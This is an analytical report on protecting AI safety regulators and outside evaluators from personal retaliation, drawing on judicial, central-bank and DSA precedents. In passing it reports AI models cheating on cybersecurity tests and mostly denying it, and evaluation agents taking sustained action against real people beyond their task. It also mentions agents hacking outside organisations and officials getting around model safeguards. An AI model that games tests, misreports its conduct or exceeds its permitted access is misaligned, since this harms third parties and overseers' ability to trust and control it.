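# Protecting AI Safety Regulators and Evaluators from Personal Retaliation

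## AI regulators and evaluators, and what counts as retaliation

AI safety regulators and evaluators test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, supervise the companies that build them and enforce the rules those companies must follow. Most work for governments, and some work for research organisations outside government and industry. Their findings can keep a product off the market or damage relations between two governments, and anyone harmed by a finding may try to punish the person who made it. A minister can dismiss an official, a company can sue a researcher, and a foreign state can bar either of them from entry or cut them off from banks. Judges, central bankers and financial supervisors have faced this danger for much longer, and their protections are the obvious models for AI oversight.

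### Who tests and supervises AI models

AI oversight bodies, the public bodies that test, supervise or enforce rules on AI models, differ considerably in their powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does research and testing. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It produces test results, many of them from before a model's release. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that in one exercise the institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models (the most capable models at the time), and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In December, the institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties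 that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. US testing depends on agreements with developers, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. Security agencies also have a role under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the process. Several departments write a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. Developers who volunteer give the government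 up to 30 days of access to those models before release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The EU has gone furthest towards ordinary regulation. Its AI Office sits inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) goes through them article by article in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office can demand technical documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access that includes source code. It can then require changes or, in the extreme case, order the developer to withdraw the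 model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and up to 1 percent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access.

The Office soon began using these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that had hacked outside organisations.

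Outside evaluators are people or organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and are independent of both government and the developer. METR, a research non-profit, is one of the best known. In August 2026 it published an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. The distinction between outside and official evaluators is not always clear, because the AI Office can appoint independent experts from its Scientific Panel to carry out an official evaluation, and those experts may keep their university posts during the work.

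### Why a finding is costly

In June 2026, a test result led to a commercial loss within days. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of the more powerful Mythos 5. US officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, and the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic took both models offline the same day (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The department lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release. In a memo quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the arrangement the company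 wanted in the long term (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*).

Fines could cost more still. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at over €9 billion.

Governments can face retaliation too. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An AI Office official who recommends a fine on an American developer therefore has to consider how Washington will react, as well as the company. Governments can also put pressure on evaluators by limiting their access to models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models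 back from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It reversed the request within three weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Telling retaliation from accountability

Personal retaliation is harm aimed at an individual official or evaluator, rather than their institution, because of a decision or finding they made at work. The White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic falls outside this definition because it deprived an institute of models, not an individual, and officials said the reason was that the US should see American products first. Trump's threat against the EU also falls outside it, because a tariff harms exporters, not the official who drafted the fine. Both actions can badly weaken oversight, but the remedies are diplomacy, budgets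 and laws on access.

Some AI officials already act as though personal consequences are likely. In November 2026, two former US officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to spare current staff from repercussions, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Their anonymity is evidence of fear, which can lead evaluators to soften their findings even if no one retaliates.

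Not every unwelcome consequence is retaliation. A company that appeals against a fine is challenging the decision rather than the person who made it. Auditors may examine how a testing team spends public money, and an employer may dismiss someone after proving misconduct. Politicians and companies may say publicly that a regulator was wrong, as Anthropic did in June when it objected that the directive against its models did not follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such criticism may well improve the regulator's next decision.

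Evaluators also make mistakes that hurt other people, which is the main reason protection cannot be absolute. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a case from its own work. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its AI agents used the internet access they had been given to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. Anyone harmed in such an incident has a fair claim to an investigation, so a rule that shielded evaluators from all questions would be indefensible.

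The two are hard to tell apart when the facts are mixed. The distinction depends mainly on motive, but someone who retaliates will rarely name the finding as the reason. Designers and reviewers can use four observable features as a proxy for motive, though these are a working test and not a legal standard.

The first question is whether the measure targets individuals. If it reverses a decision or reforms a body and leaves individuals as they were, it is not personal retaliation and the inquiry can stop. Abolishing a team of three can target its members even though it is a reorganisation on paper. The next question is timing. A measure that comes soon after a finding, or just before one is due, is suspicious, but timing alone is weak evidence because a busy regulator issues findings all the time and almost any measure will closely follow one. Proportion means comparing the measure with what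 other people received for the same conduct. Normal procedure means that the usual authority acted under rules older than the finding and gave the person notice, a hearing and reasons. Procedure probably deserves the most weight because written records can show whether it was followed. It is not enough by itself, because an employer can follow every rule and still apply the rules to only one person.

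An invented case shows how the test works. The head of a testing team at a national AI institute signs a report that a new model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks, and the developer postpones its launch. Three weeks later the developer complains to the ministry, truthfully, that she accepted a free hotel room at a conference and never declared it. The ministry audits her expenses outside the yearly cycle, then suspends her without pay and names her in a press release. The year before, two colleagues in another department received written warnings for the same omission.

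The complaint plainly targets her personally and the timing is bad, but it could still be true. Investigating it was a legitimate form of accountability, even though the developer had an obvious interest in making it. The suspension and the publicity look like retaliation, and the ministry should have to justify them. Colleagues received a warning for the same conduct, and if the ministry named her in the press release before hearing her side, it also failed to follow fair procedure. If the ordinary yearly audit had found the hotel room and led to a written warning, there would be no grounds for alleging retaliation, even with the same awkward timing.

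The US government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired that person within days, according to ABC News. The firing targeted an individual and was unusually quick, but its speed alone does not link it to any finding.

### The classic protections and their terms

Older institutions rely on four protections. One is security of office, which means that an official serves a fixed term that nobody can end early at will. It usually depends mainly on for-cause removal, a rule that an official can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or incapacity.

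A collegial decision is one that several members of a body make jointly and issue in its name, so that no member is solely responsible for it. Executive Order 14409 instead leaves the final designation of a model to the NSA director.

Anonymity limits attribution, the public disclosure of who voted for, wrote or worked on a decision. The body still answers for the decision under its own name.

Immunity is a legal bar to suing or prosecuting officials for their official acts, and they usually lose it if they acted in bad faith. Indemnification is a commitment by the employer or a fund to pay an official's legal costs and any damages. Officials need both because one who wins a lawsuit on grounds of immunity may still have paid lawyers for years.

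A state that imposes sanctions on people in a foreign country need not respect any protection that country grants them. Designation means listing a named person or body under a sanctions programme, which freezes their assets and bars others from dealing with them. Over-compliance occurs when banks and firms refuse to serve a sanctioned person even though no law that binds them requires it. A blocking statute, such as the EU's Regulation 2271/96, forbids local firms from obeying the foreign sanctions it lists.

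### Why courts, central banks and financial supervisors are the comparison

Judges, central bankers and financial supervisors all make decisions against the interests of parties with the power to retaliate. Judges rule against governments and wealthy litigants, central banks raise interest rates against the wishes of ministers facing an election, and financial supervisors can revoke a bank's licence. They have done so for long enough to show where protections held and where they failed. Financial supervisors are the most similar to the AI Office, because both demand documents, inspect firms and penalise companies that know their own business far better than any outsider.

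*Legal Protection* (Khan, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined liability, immunity and indemnification at central banks and at the supervisors housed within them. Khan concluded that legal protection helps safeguard their independence and also calls for stronger accountability. The country cases were chosen as illustrations, so they are better evidence of what such arrangements look like than of how often they work. Khan left "function-specific" protection, meaning protection fitted to the task, for further research. The idea is useful for AI oversight because a researcher who writes a test report and an official who prepares a fine face different risks.

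The comparison has limits that affect which protections will carry over. The AI bodies are young. The UK institute has three years of experience, and the AI Office has held its enforcement powers only since August. They are also small. According to Soares, the AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. In teams of that size, leaving a name off a report may not hide its author from a developer who has spent weeks in meetings with the testers.

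Many central banks and courts have their own basis in a statute or constitution, but AI bodies often do not. The UK institute, CAISI and the AI Office are all parts of larger departments, and because no separate law protects them, a minister or commissioner above them can reorganise them. They also depend on a few specialists. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess those models as even smaller, so driving out two or three people could do far more damage than it would at a large central bank.

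The last difference is that British and American testers mostly need a developer's permission to see a new model. A court, by contrast, does not need a litigant's consent to hear a case, and a bank must show regulators its records to keep its licence. The AI Office can compel access, but outside evaluators cannot, and a developer who dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to work with that person again without dismissing, suing or even criticising anyone.

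## Identifying who can retaliate and how

Anyone designing protections for AI officials and evaluators should first list who could punish them and how, because each protection works against only some threats. For example, a fixed term of office does not prevent a visa ban, and a legal defence fund cannot make employers hire someone they have shut out.

### Four kinds of retaliator

An official's own government can retaliate most directly. It can dismiss her, let her contract lapse, move her to a post without influence or prosecute her, for example for disclosing secrets. Politicians can also publicly accuse her. Nina Jankowicz, who once ran a US government board on disinformation, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (2025) that the idea of a "censorship-industrial complex" was a fiction that had profoundly affected her life.

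Legislators can also demand documents, and their inquiries can damage an organisation whatever they conclude. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. Under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits, the observatory lost its funding and its leaders and then wound down, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

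A foreign state can refuse a regulator or evaluator a visa or prosecute them under its own law, though it cannot dismiss them. It can also freeze their assets, as the United States did to a Brazilian Supreme Court judge in 2025. The harm depends on how much the person relies on that country. An AI evaluator whose collaborators, conferences and future employers are mostly in California has much more to lose from an American visa ban than a bank inspector who works only in their home country.

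A regulated firm can sue an official, complain to her employer, or subpoena her documents in a lawsuit against someone else, as OpenAI did with non-profit critics. It can also refuse to hire her later. This is the hardest form of retaliation to prove, since nobody records job offers that were never made. It matters especially in AI because a few developers employ so many of the specialists.

Hostile private individuals can threaten an official, harass her or publish her home address. They need only her name, and they often act after someone prominent has singled her out.

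### When a threat changes a decision

A simple model helps to compare these threats. A threat deters an official when

*p × L > V*

Here *p* is her own estimate of the chance that an unwelcome decision will bring retaliation that a lenient one would not. *L* is the loss she would bear personally, after any help from her employer. *V* is what she would be willing to give up to decide on the merits, including her sense of duty and her concern about the harm a dangerous model might do. If she faces several threats, she adds up the products of *p* and *L* for each.

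Suppose an official is about to sign a test report that will delay a model's release, and that *V* is worth €20,000 to her. All the figures below are invented.

| Threat | Chance (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss | What protection changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by her government | 5% | €150,000 | €7,500 | For-cause removal lowers *p* |
| Lawsuit by the developer | 10% | €80,000 | €8,000 | Immunity lowers *p*; indemnification lowers *L* |
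| Closed career in industry | 10% | €50,000 | €5,000 | A guaranteed later post lowers *L* |
| Visa ban by a foreign state | 4% | €100,000 | €4,000 | Withholding her name lowers *p*; help with travel and banking lowers *L* |
| Harassment | 20% | €15,000 | €3,000 | Withholding her name lowers *p*; home security lowers *L* |
| Total | | | €27,500 | |

The total exceeds €20,000, so she softens the report. If a for-cause rule cuts the chance of dismissal from 5 to 1 percent, the total falls to €21,500 and she still softens it. If indemnification instead cuts her loss from a lawsuit to €10,000, the total is €20,500 and she still softens it. With both protections, the total is €14,500 and she signs the report as she wrote it. A protection can therefore seem worthless when a designer assesses it alone, yet be essential to a package.

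Making a decision as a group lowers *p* for each member if the retaliator has to pick one of five people to punish. It may also lower *V*, because people who share responsibility may feel less of it. A legal duty to publish test results makes a lenient decision risky too, which reduces the extra danger of an honest one.

The model leaves out important options that officials usually have between full honesty and surrender. They can delay a report, soften a sentence or ask for one more test, and each of these concessions gives up little of *V*. Deterrence will probably show up first in such concessions, which outsiders can hardly see.

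### The visa bans of December 2025

The closest precedent for AI officials comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large online platforms to act on illegal content and to be open about how they operate. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, about €120 million, on Elon Musk's platform X. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people", and on 23 December he barred five people from the United States.

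The best known was Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market until 2024. US officials cited a letter he had sent in August 2024 reminding Musk of X's duties under the DSA, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X (Brezar, *US visa ban targets former EU Commissioner Breton*). The other four ran non-profit groups. Imran Ahmed's Center for Countering Digital Hate had published research on hate and disinformation and pressed advertisers to act on it. Clare Melford's Global Disinformation Index had rated news sites on their risk of spreading disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

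The bans rested on a policy that Rubio had set out in May in *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (2025). The policy relies on section 212(a)(3)(C) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, under which the Secretary of State can exclude a foreigner whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". The Act generally forbids exclusion for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. The Secretary can override that limit by personally determining that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake, but must then notify four committees of Congress. An internal memorandum behind the policy gave fining platforms and demanding private user data to check compliance as examples of censorship. It also extended the restrictions to close relatives.

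Rubio's stated reason was that the five had led "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to suppress American viewpoints. The underlying concern is real. Propp (2026), in *The Trump Administration Targets Europe's Content Moderation Laws*, explained that many platforms apply one set of rules worldwide, so a European requirement can lead to the removal of an American's post. But the X fine was about misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and limits on researchers' access to data, not the removal of posts, and four of the five had no public power to remove any. The State Department conceded, in a document quoted by Mitchell (2025) in *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US*, that their conduct "may have been legal" where they worked. The procedure was also poor in at least one case. Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, received no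 notice before Rubio found him deportable and needed an emergency court order to prevent his detention.

The US government left serving officials off the list. Propp suggested that this may be because the Act limits the exclusion of foreign officials for lawful beliefs or statements. That offers limited reassurance to AI Office staff, because Breton was banned more than a year after he left the Commission. Officials have to consider losses they may face after leaving their jobs, which a protection that ends with the job would not cover.

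Europe responded at first mostly with statements. French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans "intimidation and coercion", and Germany's foreign minister called them "not acceptable". The Commission asked Washington for clarification and said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if needed (Nolan, 2025, *Trump administration bars 5 prominent Europeans from the U.S.*). Two months later, members of the European Parliament were still asking for concrete steps to shield regulators and civil society. At a hearing covered in *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action* (Jahangir, 2026), Breton said the Commission had offered to help with his legal costs, but that he saw the matter as political. Von Hodenberg said diplomats had passed on signals of worse to come, including the loss of bank accounts, and that HateAid was preparing for it.

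The State Department later promised "visa and financial sanctions" against censorship in its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. A coalition of researchers sued, and on 14 July 2026 the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The ruling helps officials less than researchers, because the judge accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in acting against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. He treated Breton's case as "at most a closer case" and did not rule on any individual ban. The two sides have since filed further briefs about what the order covers, according to the case page for the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

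### How one punishment deters many

A ban on five people can change the behaviour of hundreds, because everyone who does similar work may raise their estimate of *p*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people do comparable work. Each would lose €100,000 from a ban, and their values of *V* are spread evenly between zero and €40,000. When they put the chance of a ban at 2 percent, the expected loss is €2,000, which deters about five of them. If a state then bans one colleague and the others raise their estimate to 12 percent, the expected loss rises to €12,000, which deters about 30 people, 25 more than before.

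How much the estimate rises depends on whether people can tell why the state chose that person. Under a narrow and clear rule, most of them would see that they were safe. The State Department instead called the list of five illustrative, and Rubio said he was ready to expand it "if others do not reverse course". In a cable that the press reported and the government acknowledged, the department also told consular officers to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, for fact-checking, content moderation, "compliance" and "trust and safety". Those categories cover a very large number of ordinary jobs.

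The best evidence of the effect comes from the coalition that sued, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, including two organisations led by Ahmed and Melford. The coalition told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that foreign members had declined to put their names to its annual report and had asked to be removed from its website. Many members stopped signing in at events. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, said she censored her writing and weighed even speaking invitations within the United States against the risk of detention. The coalition suspended its American events and split its yearly summit between two countries, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

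These accounts come from people who wanted to win a lawsuit, and the government dismissed them as anxiety. The court's opinion does not include a count of the members who withdrew. Still, the coalition paid for a second summit when it could no longer afford some staff positions, and that spending is better evidence than a statement of fear. The judge found the threat real because the government had already punished the leaders of two member groups for similar work.

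Punishing outsiders can also weaken a regulator, even when none of its officials are targeted. HateAid is a "trusted flagger" under the DSA, so platforms must prioritize its reports of illegal content. Regulators also learn about platforms from independent research. AI oversight bodies similarly depend on outside evaluators, so a protection plan that covers only government staff would not prevent this kind of retaliation.

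Some people respond to a threat with defiance, which would be a rise in *V* in the model. HateAid's leaders said they would not be intimidated, and at the February hearing Christel Schaldemose, who chairs the Parliament's working group on the DSA, predicted that more American pressure would increase support for the law. Public defiance is easier for politicians and campaigners, whose supporters reward it, than for a junior official whose work is out of public view.

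### When a firm and a state act together

Julie Inman Grant, who regulates online safety as Australia's eSafety commissioner, has faced pressure from a company and a foreign legislature at the same time. In April 2024 she ordered X to remove videos of the stabbing of a bishop in a Sydney church. X blocked them for users in Australia but refused to remove them worldwide, and the dispute went to the Federal Court. Elon Musk, X's owner, called her a "censorship commissar" to his very large following. She has said that she afterwards received death threats and that her family's personal details were exposed. In May the judge declined to extend a temporary order against X, and Inman Grant dropped the case in June.

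The pressure from Washington came later, in November 2025, when Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked her to testify about her treatment of American companies. The State Department has also singled out Australia, the EU and Turkey in a warning against pressing American firms to censor speech (Straight Arrow News, *State dept warns countries over coercing US tech companies into censorship*).

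Much of this was legitimate. X was entitled to challenge the order in court, where the judge largely agreed with X, and a legislature may question a foreign official. The threats and the exposure of her family were retaliation, though X and Congress may not have intended them. The firm and the state also made each other's pressure more effective. A company with a grievance gives politicians a case to pursue, and politicians can compel evidence that the company could not obtain, or would not publish, on its own. In Europe, for example, platforms answered congressional subpoenas with thousands of pages of emails, and the committee published them with the names of Commission staff visible. A designer who estimates the threat from each retaliator separately will therefore probably set *p* too low.

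Inman Grant has not visibly retreated. In August 2026 an Australian Senate committee backed a bill to give the commissioner more authority and raise penalties (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). In November she rejected warnings from Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap that new online safety legislation would lead to censorship (Stan, 2026, *Australia's online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes a possible move from a single commissioner to a committee. She is leaving the post, but that is poor evidence that the pressure worked, because her second five-year term was due to end in January 2027 anyway. Any lasting effect may be on who is willing to apply for the job next.

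### Whether European enforcement slowed

The evidence of a chilling effect is much weaker for EU officials than for researchers. The EU has continued enforcement since the bans, fining Google and opening investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the European Commission (2026) preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA. The TikTok case is the weakest test of whether officials are afraid, because TikTok's parent company is Chinese and Washington has less reason to punish officials for acting against it.

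Critics also complain that enforcement is too slow. In September 2026 members of the European Parliament demanded that the Commission force Meta to change the "addictive" design of its platforms (Digital Journal, 2026, *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children*). The same week, experts called for a new agency to close an enforcement gap (Euronews, 2026, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*). But such complaints began before the bans. Propp described members of the Parliament as already frustrated in January 2026, and the Commission had taken two years after opening its inquiry into X to impose a fine, which covered only part of the inquiry. The bans cannot explain delays that came before them, but earlier American pressure might explain some, since Vice President JD Vance attacked European content rules in February 2025 and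 Rubio announced the visa policy that May.

Several other explanations fit the same facts. Large companies appeal, so officials take time to build a case that will survive in court. The way the EU organises enforcement may be at fault, as the experts' proposal for a new agency suggests. National authorities and courts make most decisions about which speech is illegal, so the Commission does not control the whole process. Commissioners may hold back a case to protect trade talks with Washington, even if nobody working on it is afraid. Propp said softer enforcement against American platforms could calm the dispute, although he thought the Parliament would resist it. The fine on X was lower than many observers had expected, which could be due to fear, trade policy or an ordinary judgement about what was proportionate.

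Protecting individuals will not speed up a case that a commissioner is delaying for trade reasons, so it matters whether staff fear or political caution explains the delay. Reviewers could compare how long cases against American and other companies took before and after May 2025, allowing for complexity. They could also check where cases stall, since frightened staff would probably weaken drafts and ask to leave sensitive files, while political caution would probably leave finished drafts waiting for approval. Neither pattern is visible in published decisions, so an AI oversight body that wants to detect intimidation should keep dated drafts, record who asked for each change and survey its staff anonymously, starting before any threats arrive.

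## Protecting the post: terms of office and removal

Dismissal is usually the simplest form of retaliation open to a government, since a minister can often do it with a letter. Security of office makes that harder. Anyone drafting it has to settle how long the term lasts, whether it can be renewed, whether colleagues' terms end at different times, what justifies removal, who decides, whether the official keeps working in the meantime, and which jobs she may take afterwards. A mistake on one point can undo the rest. Existing institutions have made very different choices:

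| Office | Term | Renewable? | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve governor | 14 years | Not after a full term | The President, for cause |
| US Federal Trade commissioner | 7 years | Yes | The President, at will since June 2026 |
| Executive Board member, European Central Bank (ECB) | 8 years | No | The EU's Court of Justice, at the ECB's request |
| Governor of an EU national central bank | At least 5 years | National law decides | National authorities, on two stated grounds, with review by the Court of Justice |
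| Judge, European Court of Human Rights | 9 years | No | Two-thirds of the other judges |

### Length and renewal

A term should at least outlast the government that makes the appointment, so that the official does not depend on one minister throughout. Long terms also give people time to learn the work. But they keep poor appointees in office longer too, and in AI even a good appointee's expertise may become outdated. Someone who began a fourteen-year term in 2016 would serve until 2030, although nothing like today's language models existed when she started.

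Whether a term can be renewed matters more than how long it lasts. A government that must give reasons to dismiss an official can normally decline to renew her without giving any. In the invented example in the previous section, an official softened her report once her expected loss passed €20,000. Suppose a second term is worth €80,000 to her, and an unwelcome finding raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Her expected loss is then €24,000, which is enough to make her soften the report even if she faces no other threat.

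Renewable terms can expose officials to retaliation for their decisions. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once if no member state objected. In May 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor. American officials named appeals he had helped to decide and complained that the rulings went beyond the questions the parties had raised. His six colleagues replied in a letter that the rulings were the work of the whole body, and that tying reappointment to particular cases would damage trust in the body's independence. Chang still left, and the United States began blocking all new appointments in 2017. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear an appeal.

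Washington's complaint was serious, administrations of both parties shared it, and the WTO's rules offered few other ways to press it. But every remaining member in a first term now knew which kind of ruling could block their reappointment.

In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten analysed dissents at the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges then served renewable six-year terms and needed their own governments to renominate them. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government when it was a party to the case. Judges' general views on how far to defer to states had a stronger effect, and Voeten's overall assessment of their impartiality was favourable. Renewable terms therefore seem to bias some decisions in the cases where the appointing government has most at stake, but not the court as a whole.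 The member states replaced renewable terms with a single nine-year term in 2010.

A single term is better than a renewable one for an official whose findings may embarrass the government that appoints her. However, it forces out experienced people, which hurts in a field with few specialists, and it makes her next job more important to her. A body that needs to keep its experts longer could lengthen the single term instead of adding a second.

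### Staggered terms

Where several members share the decisions, their terms can end in different years, so that no government replaces them all at once. If a body has *n* seats with terms of *T* years, and a government lasts *g* years, that government fills about

*n × g / T*

seats. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, so a four-year presidency should fill two seats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and a four-year presidency fills nearly three, a majority. To keep one government below half the seats, *T* must be more than twice *g*, which means more than eight years where governments last four. That sits awkwardly with the case for shorter terms in a fast-moving field.

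The formula assumes that people serve their full terms, which did not happen at the FTC in early 2025. The former chair resigned after the change of president, as is customary, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats. President Trump then fired both Democrats. Staggered terms spread out scheduled departures but don't prevent dismissals, so they are useful only alongside a rule on removal. A body with a single director cannot stagger terms, but the director's term can still end midway between elections.

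### Reasons for removal

Two decisions of 29 June 2026 settled how far American law allows for-cause rules.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress may not bar the president from firing FTC commissioners without cause. The statute had allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these when he fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

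Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who needs others to exercise it for him. In his view, voters can hold the President responsible for what those people do only if he can control them, and he can control them only if he can dismiss them. An unelected official whom the President cannot remove is therefore not accountable to voters at all. Roberts added that such officials are still subject to politics, because they often become more dependent on Congress. He rejected a looser test, under which Congress could protect officials whenever that was reasonable, because it would let Congress shield whole departments from presidential control. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which most independent agencies rested.

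Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution does not address removal and leaves the matter to Congress and the President, who had together built such agencies for about 140 years. She wrote that some decisions should also depend on "judgment, expertise, and the public good". Her examples included nuclear energy and chemical hazards, which are closely related to AI safety.

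Justice Neil Gorsuch, a member of the majority, agreed that the President must be able to remove commissioners, but warned that presidents now control the rule-making and in-house judging that Congress gave these agencies on the assumption that they were independent. A company that survives one agency's investigation may face a new rule from another, and Gorsuch was concerned about what such coordinated powers could do to people who are out of favour. His remedy was for courts to take those powers away from agencies rather than protect the people who run them.

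The accountability argument deserves weight outside the United States too. An official who can order a product off the market is making a political choice about how much risk the public should bear, and voters should have some say in it. The argument is much weaker for factual findings. Whether a model helped a tester break into a computer does not depend on who won the election, and a minister who can dismiss the tester gains influence over what the tester reports. Threats of dismissal also tend to be private, so voters cannot judge a leader for making them. A government can keep the political choice by setting the acceptable level of risk in a published rule, and leave officials who are protected from dismissal to report whether a model meets it. American constitutional law draws a different line, because the Supreme Court asked whether an office carries executive power, and the FTC plainly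 did.

Slaughter's case concerned the heads of agencies. *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, says the decision does not directly address lower-ranking officers or civil servants but gives the government an argument that the President's power extends to them. Ordinary civil service law still protects most of them. Gorsuch pointed out that presidents can reduce the number protected by classifying posts as policy-making, and that a 2026 rule did so for "tens of thousands" more. Most people who test AI models for a government are civil servants, not commissioners, so the classification of their posts may matter more to them than whether the President can remove FTC commissioners.

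The Federal Reserve was the exception. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038, while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years.

The government argued that only the President can judge whether there is cause. Roberts, again writing for the majority, answered that the decision to remove is the President's, but courts must still work out what limits Congress set. The government argued in the alternative that "cause" is a very low bar, while Cook argued that it is a very high one. The majority rejected both and spoke of a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The government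 also claimed that courts cannot keep an official in post during a lawsuit, but the majority found that courts of equity had long done so for people with a good claim.

Cook won on procedure, and the ruling did not settle whether her alleged conduct would be cause. The majority held that a fixed term that can end early only for cause carries a right to notice and a hearing, and that Trump had given her neither. At a minimum, he owed her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The hearing could be short and informal.

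The exception rests on the history of American central banking since the eighteenth century, which no new regulator can claim. It also depends on very few votes, since only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Jones Day noted that justices on both sides of Cook's case saw unanswered questions about how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have this protection.

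### Manufactured cause

A for-cause rule gives anyone who wants to remove an official a reason to look for misconduct. Slaughter, who had no effective protection, was dismissed in a letter that contained no accusation against her. Cook has kept her job but has spent more than a year under a public accusation of fraud.

Manufactured cause is an accusation, true or false, that someone makes or seeks out to satisfy a removal rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten has an error in old mortgage, tax or expense papers that would look bad in a headline. On a board of seven, the chance that at least one member has such an error is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. Someone with access to the files and an interest in the board's votes could search for such an error in an opponent's papers and ignore the same error in an ally's. Proving that the error exists therefore does not show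 that it is the real reason for the dismissal.

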